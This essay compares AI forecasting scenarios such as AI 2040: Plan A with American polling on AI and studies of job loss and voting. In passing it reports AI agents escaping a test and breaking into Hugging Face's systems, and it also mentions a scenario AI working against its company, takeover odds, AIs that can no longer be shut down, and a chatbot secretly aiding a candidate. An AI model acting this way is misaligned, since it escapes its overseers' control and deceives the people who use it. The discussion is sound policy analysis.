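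New Consensus has a better reason to assume that the government will still need its people. Its *Mission for America* calls for up to 30 million new workers to build power grids, factories and homes. The group expects AI to replace office staff first and robots to replace manual workers more slowly, because somebody has to pay to build, install and maintain every robot. If so, a government that wants to rebuild the country in 2029 has a practical reason to listen to the people who would do the work.

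But Park tells car workers in Flint that most of their jobs will eventually disappear as well, and promises them a 20-hour week. By then the government would own much of the AI and need far less of their labour, so they would depend on elections to keep their say over it.

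## July 2026: public support as a premise of AI 2040: Plan A

The *AI 2027* team published its recommendations on 9 July 2026 as a second long scenario. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the team says the scenario describes what should happen rather than what will, but calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

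Thomas Larsen led the work on *AI 2040: Plan A*, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the 90-page text and its supplements. *Plan A* recommends a plan to governments and predicts what would happen if they carried it out. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America "makes only good choices" in the story. Other countries behave as they naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America when it suits them.

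*AI 2040: Plan A* takes care to show that China would be following its own incentives, the test Kokotajlo had set for such plans, but it exempts the United States from that test. Voters are the most obvious reason an American president might adopt such a plan, so the exemption covers the step at which the public could matter most.

### How likely the authors think it is

Five of the six authors estimated how likely the United States is to follow each of several plans. They gave Plan A between 3% and 15%, as Hamamoto reports from a supplement by Eli Lifland. All five considered Plan D, a race at nearly full speed, the most likely, at between 25% and 50%.

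Lifland's percentages for Plan A and Plan D are estimates of outcomes, not of public support. He estimates a 42% chance of a "great future" if governments attempt Plan A from early 2029, and a 10% chance under Plan D. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D.

Kokotajlo has since become slightly more hopeful. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare in August, said Kokotajlo had afterwards raised his estimate of Plan A's likelihood from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D's from 30% to 20%. *AI 2040: Plan A* treats China's agreement as plausible, so most of the remaining doubt presumably concerns Washington.

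### 2027 and 2028: a weak law and a loud campaign

*AI 2040: Plan A* opens in 2027 with 165 million American workers and millions of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the Act matters but that "we're still in a race". Voters may have demanded the Act, but it doesn't slow AI development, much as the public in *AI 2027* gets job training rather than a slowdown.

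In *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. By then, the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and power is concentrating in the President and a few chief executives, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. Kokotajlo says he is not confident about the election. He reasons that if AI companies spend more than the Pentagon and become the largest firms in the world, people will surely argue about them. That is a sensible guess, but it infers public feeling from investment rather than from evidence about voters. Chris McGuire of CFR also expects AI to be the top issue of 2028, though he admits that it was not on Gallup's latest list of important issues when he wrote.

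Both candidates keep getting questions about AI and "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail". The authors sort the options into five plans:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence with light regulation |
| C | Lets the leading company spend a few months of its lead on safety |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme to gain time |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each side can check |
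| S | Seeks a worldwide halt with no end date |

Voters' questions matter in the scenario because without them the candidates could have said little about AI, as politicians considering a 2028 run were doing in the summer of 2026. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found likely Democratic contenders avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, warned them that Vice President JD Vance might call for a halt to data centre construction first and make anyone who followed him look slow. Such rivalry could well lead candidates to propose the dramatic ideas in the scenario.

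It is harder to say whether voters choose Plan A, because the scenario doesn't name the winner of the election. Kokotajlo says only that the winner will carry out the policy they argued for in the debates. That leaves open whether people voted for a deal with China or for a candidate who happened to favour one. The scenario also requires a president to keep a campaign promise that the richest companies in the country oppose.

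The campaign fits the other plans equally well. In the appendix on Plan D, the president promises "light-touch AI regulation", and in the one on Plan S, a new president wants nobody to "build god". The same public mood could precede any of five very different policies, just as it could precede either of the committee's two votes in *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* predicts that AI will be a huge issue and that a race is the most likely outcome, which seems to imply that there will probably be a race even though voters care a great deal about AI.

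The general election may also come too late to give voters a real choice on AI. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that every candidate will sound cautious about AI by autumn 2028, so the decisive votes will be in the primaries, and campaigners need to find or persuade candidates by the end of 2027. If so, the debates in which the scenario's candidates compare plans are a poor guide to what either would do.

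### 2029: the agreement and the elections after it

In 2029 the President declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes international cooperation. China's leaders accept. They have been worrying about job losses, unrest, uncontrolled AI and what America might do to them if it got superintelligence first. Both countries declare their large stocks of AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause the training of new models, while existing models continue to serve customers. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined them in a body called the Consortium.

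In Alexander's account, a series of alarming incidents convinces the American government that events are out of control. Its analysts insist that slowing down unilaterally would hand China the lead, so it seeks a joint agreement. Officials have their own reasons to act, as the Oversight Committee did. Voters permit the deal by electing somebody who argued for it. They may also have made the President act sooner, but the incidents and the fear of China would have existed without pressure from voters.

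Keeping the agreement is politically harder than making it, because it has to last eleven years, through the elections of 2032 and 2036. Alexander thinks the biggest danger of moving too slowly is that the deal falls apart, citing New START, the nuclear arms treaty that expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The Iran deal is the more worrying precedent because the United States left it in 2018 under a president who had campaigned against it.

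*AI 2040: Plan A* relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. Either government can destroy the data centres built under the agreement, and America's are in Mongolia and China's in Canada to make them easy to seize. Kokotajlo expects that using this power in peacetime would crash the economy. That should discourage a president from leaving the agreement, and it would give voters a reason to reject a candidate who promised to leave.

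Plan A also shifts a burden onto people who don't vote in the United States or China. Canadians would host Chinese data centres that America plans to seize if the deal breaks down. Hosts would receive payments, jobs and a share in the new economy, according to the text hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*. Alexander describes the other members of the regime as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Given the local opposition when the Army wanted to put missiles around Boston and Chicago, Canadian consent seems a large assumption.

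### Published research as a substitute for leaks

"Total research transparency" is the part of the plan that would do most for citizens. From 2030, companies may train new models only in monitored data centres that publish what happens inside them, while people's conversations with AI stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to a conventional regulator, partly because a regulator is a few people who may lack expertise or whom a company may win over, whereas published research lets scientists and campaign groups everywhere judge for themselves. He also argues that Congress and the Supreme Court could hardly restrain a president's use of AI if they didn't know how the AIs had been trained or what the president had told them to do.

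He also imagines a chatbot with 100 million American users that secretly tries to help its maker's favourite candidate. OpenBrain's secret instructions to its 2028 model were a milder version of this. Under Plan A, outsiders could find such instructions if the company had trained them into the model, so the public would no longer depend on an employee willing to tell a newspaper.

Citizens who found something alarming would still have to persuade their governments to act on it. AI 2040: Plan A says that if one member of the Consortium dislikes another's research, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it", and those talks are between governments. The St Louis baby teeth were also independent evidence, and the nuclear test ban still took nearly five years.

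### The dividend and the end of most jobs

In *Plan A*, companies run 60 million AI agents at 20 times human speed by 2033, according to a passage quoted in Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* AIs and robots do about 20% of all labour by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. In the version Hamamoto read in October, 52% of Americans have jobs in 2033 and 17% in 2038. The scenario's figures have been revised since July, and other accounts give a low point for employment of 12%, or of 8% in the mid-2030s.

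In AI 2040: Plan A, most people live on a citizens' dividend. As Buteau describes it, governments auction permits for scarce automation capacity, and America distributes most of the fees to its adults. Each receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. By 2040 nobody's income is below $10 million. When the scenario launched, the figures were $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, so the exact sums deserve little weight. Plan A describes them as uncertain and expresses confidence only that AI will transform the economy.

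Alexander says that "the electorate solves this" with a dividend, the only policy in the plan that he credits directly to voters. They find the will to do it because they, like politicians and journalists, come to rely on convincing AI forecasts that the recommended policies will work and that the alternatives are mass poverty or worse. Without that advice, he thinks the political system would be as gridlocked as it is now. The public's judgement also depends on AI in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where politicians rely on an AI's advice. Plan A's advisers are safer because outsiders can see how their makers trained them.

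America behaves less well in how it shares the dividend. People in other countries receive on average $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, by then less than a hundredth of the American payment. Plan A doesn't present this as fair and calls it "a concession to political reality", presumably meaning that Americans would refuse to share equally. Expected public opinion therefore limits what the United States gives foreigners but not what it agrees with China, though plenty of voters might object to those agreements too.

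A payment funded from permits leaves open who controls the state. By 2038 roughly five in six adults have no job, which makes them dependent on the state in the way Kulveit and colleagues warned about. Plan A relies on open research and on spreading AI across many companies and countries to keep anyone from exploiting that dependence. Around 2040, once people are sure that the AIs share human goals, governments add another protection by giving the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", including the nuclear weapons, so that an AI can refuse a president who attempts a coup. Humans go on making policy. Regulators loosen the rules until people could no longer shut the AIs down, and because this happens gradually, there need never be a vote on it.

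James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that people would accept losing nearly all jobs, and he considers 50% growth in a single year close to fantasy. He concedes that Plan A acknowledges uncertainty about the economics. Alexander thinks there will be enough wealth to satisfy everyone. To help with this, he suggests confining the most intensive growth to special zones, so that nobody has a 200-storey factory built next to their home. This would address local opposition better than it would address the loss of work.

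### Would leaders see AI this way, and would they stop at regulation?

A reader who commented on the announcement praised the scenario's detail but thought its political assumptions needed spelling out. By 2028 in the scenario, the country's leaders have adopted the AI safety community's view that there is a race to superintelligence and that any decision about AI is also a decision about China. The reader said an ordinary presidential candidate would see AI and China as separate issues and find the idea of superintelligence absurd. The reader added that the government had spent its energy on Iran, Venezuela and Greenland even though China was already America's greatest foreign challenge.

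Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had accused the team of reinforcing the idea of a race with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that they used the idea because "that's where D.C. is at", but he allowed that Ngo might be right that it would be better to deny that anyone can win. If policymakers already see AI as a contest with China, the reader's objection is somewhat weaker. But politicians who see it that way will want to win, which makes it easier to win support for Plan B or D than for Plan A.

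The same reader asked why the government doesn't just take over the AI companies. People dislike the companies and their chief executives, and when candidates compete over the most salient issue, the simplest answer wins. The Defense Production Act and past nationalisations offer legal routes. The reader also noted that Americans once banned alcohol, so they are capable of drastic measures.

This criticism is stronger than it first looks, even though a government takeover does appear in Plan B. There the government merges the big American laboratories into one project that the president ultimately controls, but it does so to beat China, not to please voters. Kokotajlo objects that if all the leading companies are in one country, a government can nationalise them and "one man controls all the AIs". That is a good argument against a takeover, but it doesn't show that an angry electorate would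 reject one. Prohibition needed decades of organised campaigning, which suggests that anger alone would not bring about a takeover quickly. On the other hand, Congress kept the production of bomb material in government hands in 1946, when there was far less public hostility towards the people who had built the bomb.

The reader also thinks the plan is unstable in principle, because a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous would never leave it to private firms, and one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. This goes too far, since governments let private companies run nuclear power stations under inspection, and Plan A does something similar with data centres.

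### Who supplies the political will?

AI 2040: Plan A predicts "strong opposition to Plan A from the leading AI companies", which would lose power under it and would convince themselves that the plan is bad for the country. hardlyworking1, who admires the plan, points out that the scenario doesn't explore this opposition further because it assumes that America acts well, and asks how anyone would get and sustain the political will for such drastic change.

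This opposition already exists. Political groups funded by AI billionaires have spent heavily against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Some of the industry may accept parts of the programme, since both parties and the big technology companies are converging on a public stake in AI wealth, according to Noema, though companies would find it harder to accept publishing their research than sharing money.

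Kokotajlo, quoted by thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers that a recommendation can describe what would be good even if the people it addresses probably won't listen. Alexander adds that the plan can serve as a "floor", so that when a politician offers a ban on data centres or a retraining scheme, voters can ask whether it would lead to as good an outcome. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready.

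These are fair reasons to publish, but Kokotajlo makes a stronger claim for the method. He compares scenarios to military war games, and gives the example of the Japanese navy gaming its 1942 attack on Midway. The officer playing the Americans put their fleet in the right place and wrecked the Japanese one, but the planners dismissed the result because the Americans couldn't know the Japanese fleet was coming. A president can't assume that Congress, the AI companies or the voters will follow him the way a commander can assume his own ships will follow orders, yet Plan A assumes that all of them support him. A war game of the plan would need players for each of them who were free to refuse.

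### What changed after AI 2027

Unlike in *AI 2027*, people in Plan A debate the danger openly without needing a leak, the candidates' options include stopping, and the next president takes office before AI research runs by itself. Citizens also get a share of the proceeds by right, not as emergency relief. Jobs, which worried the protesters of 2026 and 2027 most, still rank only fourth on Kokotajlo's list of problems the plan must solve, behind loss of control, concentration of power and a third world war.

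After publication, the team also changed its mind about the role of domestic regulation. Kokotajlo now regrets that "nothing important" happens in the story before the deal with China, because he thinks serious regulation at home would probably come first and make a deal easier. He notes that domestic demand for it is high whatever China does. On 5 August the team proposed four tentative ideas, including a temporary pause on more capable models and a rule that companies reserve perhaps 70% of their computing power for outside customers. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies should cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from about half to roughly 10%, leaving more for useful products and lower prices.

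This gives the public a better role than the scenario does. Congress can pass such a law without China's consent. Voters can press for it in any election, and cheaper products would give them a reason to like a slowdown, whether or not they believe in superintelligence.

*AI 2040: Plan A* uses 2030 because it was Larsen's central estimate and because the scenarios were meant to cover different possible dates. The date was not moved to give voters more time. Kokotajlo expects things to go faster. He told the senators there was about an even chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. In that case, the President who is supposed to choose between the five plans would take office after the intelligence explosion had begun.

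## 2025 and 2026: polls on AI beside the scenarios' numbers

Kokotajlo expects Americans to argue about AI in 2028 because the companies will be spending so much. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's net approval at −35% in July 2027, and the share of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem at 20% that October. Polls of Americans up to November 2026 give a better test of these two figures. Neither date has arrived, so the polls can only show how far opinion would still have to move.

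### What a net approval of −35% means

OpenBrain's net approval of −35 is 25% approving minus 60% disapproving, with 15% unsure. Few prominent politicians are this unpopular. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Trump, Key Administration Officials and Democratic Congressional Leaders* (2026) reports a survey of 10,247 adults from 9 to 15 November. Trump's rating was 34% favourable and 64% unfavourable, a net of −30. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, had 22% and 49%, a net of −27, and 26% had not heard of him. Among people with an opinion, about 29% would approve of OpenBrain, slightly fewer than the 35% who liked Trump and the 31% who liked Schumer.

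Net approval also depends on how many people have an opinion. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March and found that 74% had heard of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. If OpenBrain were no better known than that, and the people who knew it split between approval and disapproval as they do in the story, 22% would approve and 52% would disapprove. Net approval would be about −30, even though nobody liked the company any better than in the story.

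### Views of AI in general

Americans have become more negative about AI since 2025. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September 2026 the figure was 53%, with 34% expecting more good than harm, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

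Part of the change may be a return to earlier attitudes. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), written with Bentley University, reports that 39% say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. In the scenario, young people are the most likely to call an AI a close friend, whereas real young people have been turning against AI while using it.

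In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since the question was first asked in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The same respondents split almost evenly on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally.

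The table compares five polls. "Took no side" includes middle answers, unsure answers and refusals, and the last column excludes those people.

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Question | Negative | Positive | Took no side | Net | Positive among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 adults | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 39% | −43 | 15% |
| Gallup and Bentley, May | 3,270 adults | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% | −30 | 19% |
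| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 1,277 adults | Effect on society | 39% | 11% | 50% | −28 | 22% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 adults | More harm or more good in your daily life | 55% | 34% | 11% | −21 | 38% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 adults | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% | −15 | 42% |

In every poll, critics outnumber supporters, but the net ranges from −15 to −43. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared all of these polls except Reuters/Ipsos, plus a fifth survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and also found more negative views than positive ones. He used only polls with randomly chosen samples because panels that anyone can join sometimes produce absurd results. He adds that the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one when Pew first asked its question in 2021, and by more than five to one now.

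The most negative nets in these polls come from the questions that let people avoid taking a side, whereas in the OpenBrain example a large undecided group pulled the net towards zero. When Gallup offered "equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer, more than half chose it and only 9% were positive. When Ipsos offered no middle answer, the positive share was 33 points higher than Gallup's and the negative share only 18 points higher. The questions and months differ, so the comparison is rough, but people in the middle seem to lean towards AI when they have to choose. Pew's question also measures feelings, and somebody can be more concerned than excited about a technology and still approve of it.

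*AI 2027* doesn't give the wording of the poll question behind its −35%. Few of its respondents are unsure, which suggests the question had no middle option, like the last two in the table, where AI in general rated between −15 and −21. Fortune (2026) reports a March poll of registered voters in which AI rated below Immigration and Customs Enforcement (−18) and above the Democratic Party (−22), which puts it at about −20. AI was therefore unpopular in 2026, but less so than the scenario's company in 2027.

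### Companies and their chiefs

People can dislike a company more or less than its product, so the closest real counterpart to OpenBrain's rating is a poll about companies, reported in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). The consultancy Veleonis and the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters about eight technology companies in early May, by text message and landline. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI had net ratings between −20 and −42. OpenBrain's −35 is within that range, but the poll took place more than a year before the scenario reaches that figure.

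There are good reasons not to rely on this survey. It gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a net rating of −51, which requires at least 51% of people to view him unfavourably, but YouGov found at about the same time that only 46% of Americans had heard of him. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults in late April and found 18% favourable, 28% unfavourable, 24% neither and 31% who didn't know him. That is a net rating of −10, and only −22 among those with a view.

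The same gap appears in the ratings of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Veleonis puts his net rating at −66. A January survey for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the big technology companies and had no reason to flatter him, found 34% favourable and 49% unfavourable, a net rating of −15. Registered voters probably follow the news more closely than other adults, and people who answer a pollster's text message may have stronger views, but I doubt that these differences account for 50 points. If the survey's results were as harsh for the companies as for their chiefs, OpenAI's true rating could be less negative than −20.

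People view the AI industry's leaders more negatively than AI itself. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 24% said they had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% said they had not much or none, a difference of −50 points. In the same survey, the difference between people expecting good and harm from AI was −19 points, so many people who distrust the leaders expect the technology to help them. Young adults are at least as suspicious. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, reports a CNBC survey of about 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 in which 69% didn't trust Altman to act responsibly on AI.

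Veleonis found that Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had an average net favorability of +20 points among voters, although Google and Microsoft are among the largest developers and sellers of AI. People presumably judge these companies by their search, shopping and office software. A company that only makes AI lacks that goodwill, which makes OpenBrain's unpopularity easier to believe.

The name used in the question also affects the results. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of respondents had heard of "ChatGPT (OpenAI)", compared with the 74% who recognised the company's name alone in a March survey. Only about half recognised Anthropic in either survey, yet it ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands, according to Axios (2026). That ranking is hard to reconcile with a net rating of −20 or worse, unless the people who know a company well enough to rate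 it are also the people who like it.

The scenario's mix of eager use and dislike already exists. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly, while 58% had little or no trust in it. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in August that "the public has a negative view of AI" and called this a crisis of trust. He doubted that any publicity campaign could reverse it. Max Harms expected good public relations to win most people over by 2028, but so far the polls have moved the other way.

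Some of the hostility to AI comes from opposition to data centres, which *AI 2027* hardly mentions as a cause. In that scenario, people resent AI mainly for taking jobs. In the October poll for ABC and the Post, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, and even more opposed building them nearby. In May, a third of Veleonis' respondents said they would oppose a local project whatever its details, and half cited electricity, water or other environmental concerns. *Europe 2031* fits these polls better, since its populists demand a halt to construction.

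### Slowing down, stopping and regulating

In March 2028 of the scenario, most voters want AI to stop. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing and about a third gave no opinion. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) had already reported that 77% wanted companies to take their time and get AI right.

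Stopping AI development is less popular than slowing it, at least when people can choose between them. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four answers about the pace of development, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. Both results can be true of the same public, because many people will support a pause if a pollster proposes one but prefer a gentler option if it is also offered. So whether a forecast that "most" voters want AI to stop is right depends on the question, and by Quinnipiac's question, support in September 2026 was about 20 points short of a majority.

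Larger majorities support regulation. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI developers even if these slowed development, and 9% opposed them. But respondents gave up nothing by expressing support, and the questions didn't specify who would write the standards. Veleonis found that 58% wanted more federal regulation and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate responsibly.

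In *AI 2027*, officials justify the race by pointing to China, but the public isn't persuaded. Most real poll respondents also favor safety over racing when they have to choose. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% prioritized safe development and 23% staying ahead of the world, and Balara (2025) reports about the same split among voters in a Fox News survey. But when AP-NORC asked separately how important it is to compete with China on AI, a little under half of respondents said extremely or very important. A president who wanted to race would start with that large minority and would have to persuade fewer people than the forced choice suggests.

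### Parties

Democrats and Republicans were closer in their concern about AI than on almost anything else in American politics, but the gap may be widening. In Pew's June survey, quoted by Roser, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. By comparison, 67% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats viewed Trump favourably in November. But about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans said in the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. In the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, Republicans narrowly called AI good for society, by 51% to 47%, while 63% of Democrats called it bad.

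Opinion of OpenAI is also dividing by party. In the annual Harris reputation poll, the company's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios. Anthropic's gap was only one point, according to The Washington Times (2026).

In *AI 2027*, the main candidates in the 2028 campaign agree about nearly everything on AI. Some agreement is plausible, because concern is so common among Republicans that a Republican candidate has reason to sound cautious. Trump's position makes agreement less likely. He opposes slowing down, his supporters tend to follow him, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI in October. Few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so either could gain one by moving first.

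### Britain and China

Britons resemble Americans here. Most have negative opinions of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, though tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. Governments have heavily restricted both industries for decades without closing either, so public disapproval of an industry does not necessarily lead to its closure.

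Published polls show much more positive views of AI in China. The 2024 *Ipsos AI Monitor* found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and people may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes, so the true gap is probably smaller. If the gap is real, Chinese leaders who agree to slow AI development in these scenarios would be acting on their own fears, not their public's.

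### AI as the most important problem

Public dislike of AI is therefore close to what *AI 2027* predicted, and ahead of schedule on some questions, but salience is far lower than predicted. Gallup asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and accepts any answer, according to its July 2026 questionnaire (Gallup, 2026). The tables in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* have no row for AI between April and October 2026. The nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1% in October, while the scenario predicts 20% for AI a year later.

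Some people who fear losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment", but the comparison is fair because the scenario's 20% comes from the same question and has the same defect. AI is not prominent in other countries' answers either. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the leading answers to a similar question, asked in 107 countries between March and October 2025, were the economy, work, governance and safety. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Americans most often named politics, which came first in only eight other countries.

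Many people fear AI but few name it unprompted, and one reason may be that they expect the harm to fall on others. In the Bentley survey, 79% thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete. That share had risen seven points in a year, so the gap is closing slowly. The even split over whether AI is good "for you" also fits this explanation. People also report more worry when a question names a danger than when they have to think of it themselves. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but the next month hardly anyone volunteered it to Gallup.

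AI's low salience in 2026 is consistent with the scenario, where AI becomes a priority only after the leak. Answers to this question can change quickly, as when coronavirus rose from almost nothing in February 2020 to about 45% in April. But that rise happened because the pandemic closed schools and workplaces. In the scenario, unemployment is still ordinary when the memo comes out, so the newspaper story has to cause most of the jump.

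The summer of 2026 gives some idea of how much news alone can change public opinion. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of those calls. The share who thought AI was harming society rose by three points between August and September, and Gallup's technology category was still at 1% in October. The news in the fictional memo is worse, because an AI already running much of the company may be working against it. Even so, the scenario's 20% looks too high for a leak alone. It would be more believable if many more people had by then lost work to AI or knew somebody who had.

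## Job losses and payments, from the China shock to the AI dividend proposals of 2026

In the scenarios, people who lose work to AI get angry, and governments try to calm them with training, unemployment insurance or cheques, as the White House and Congress do in *AI 2027*. Americans have lost work to a new competitor before, and the federal government has tried each of these remedies, so there is evidence on how voters react and how much the remedies calm them.

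### Job loss and votes

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports tripled within a decade. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) attributes the loss of 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to this "China shock". The Hamilton Project (2011) estimates that people who lose a job they have held for years typically earn 15 to 25% less each year for the rest of their working lives, or about $220,000 less in total.

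Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, measured how the China shock affected elections. They calculated each local labour market's exposure from the rise in Chinese imports in each industry and the share of local people who worked in it. They counted only the part of the rise that came from China's growing ability to export, because imports can also rise when American demand changes. They then compared a district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

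Between 2002 and 2010 the chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the heavily exposed district, though the data are consistent with anything from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Turnout rose by 2.6 points more. In presidential elections the Republican share of the vote rose by about one point more in heavily exposed counties, both by 2008 and by 2016. Even so, Autor and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency in 2016 if import growth had been half as large and nothing else had changed.

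The China shock had almost no effect on which party won House seats until 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization. In *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, Che, Lu and colleagues (2020) found that exposed counties moved towards the Democrats in the 2000s, when House Democrats voted for trade protection more often than Republicans did. That gain disappeared after the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative movement, in 2010. Autor and colleagues find that from then on, exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans and other exposed areas became more likely to elect liberal Democrats, while moderate Democrats lost in both.

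So job loss left voters open to being won over, but it took years to become clear who would win them. Trade policy took even longer to change. Members of Congress from districts exposed to Chinese imports voted for protectionist bills more often, but the United States did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018.

A newer study is closer to what AI might do, because its results hold for layoffs outside manufacturing. American employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) uses about 85,000 of these notices to compare counties that had a large layoff with similar counties in the same state that did not. The typical layoff affected 206 workers, about 1% of the local labour force. In later elections, the Democrats' margin over the Republicans grew by 0.5 points,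 measured as a share of voting-age citizens. Hardly anyone switched parties, so the change came from who turned out. The layoffs had no detectable effect on who won, and voters did not clearly punish incumbents.

In *AI 2027*, unemployment rises by about one percentage point in the year to October 2027, or roughly 1.7 million people, as many as the China shock put out of manufacturing in seven years. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues say their half-point effect is about what one would expect from a one-point rise in a county's unemployment rate. By that measure, the scenario's job losses would decide only a close election.

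Both studies compare one place with another, though, so they don't measure the effect of anything that moves the whole country at once, such as a year of alarming headlines about AI. Margalit (2011) found that a president lost more votes over job losses caused by foreign competition than over other job losses, especially when the employer had moved the work abroad. Voters may well react the same way to layoffs caused by AI, if they can tell which ones those are.

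### Did retraining help?

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who had lost their jobs to imports. It paid for training and added weekly payments after unemployment insurance ran out. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that in more than six years at the start, the government approved none of the 26 applications it received, because Congress had tightened the law's wording and the commission in charge interpreted it even more strictly. Under looser rules, 1.3 million workers entered the programme between 1975 and 1981. Then President Reagan cut the payments, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% the next year. Trade unions called the programme "burial insurance". Congress let it lapse in 2022.

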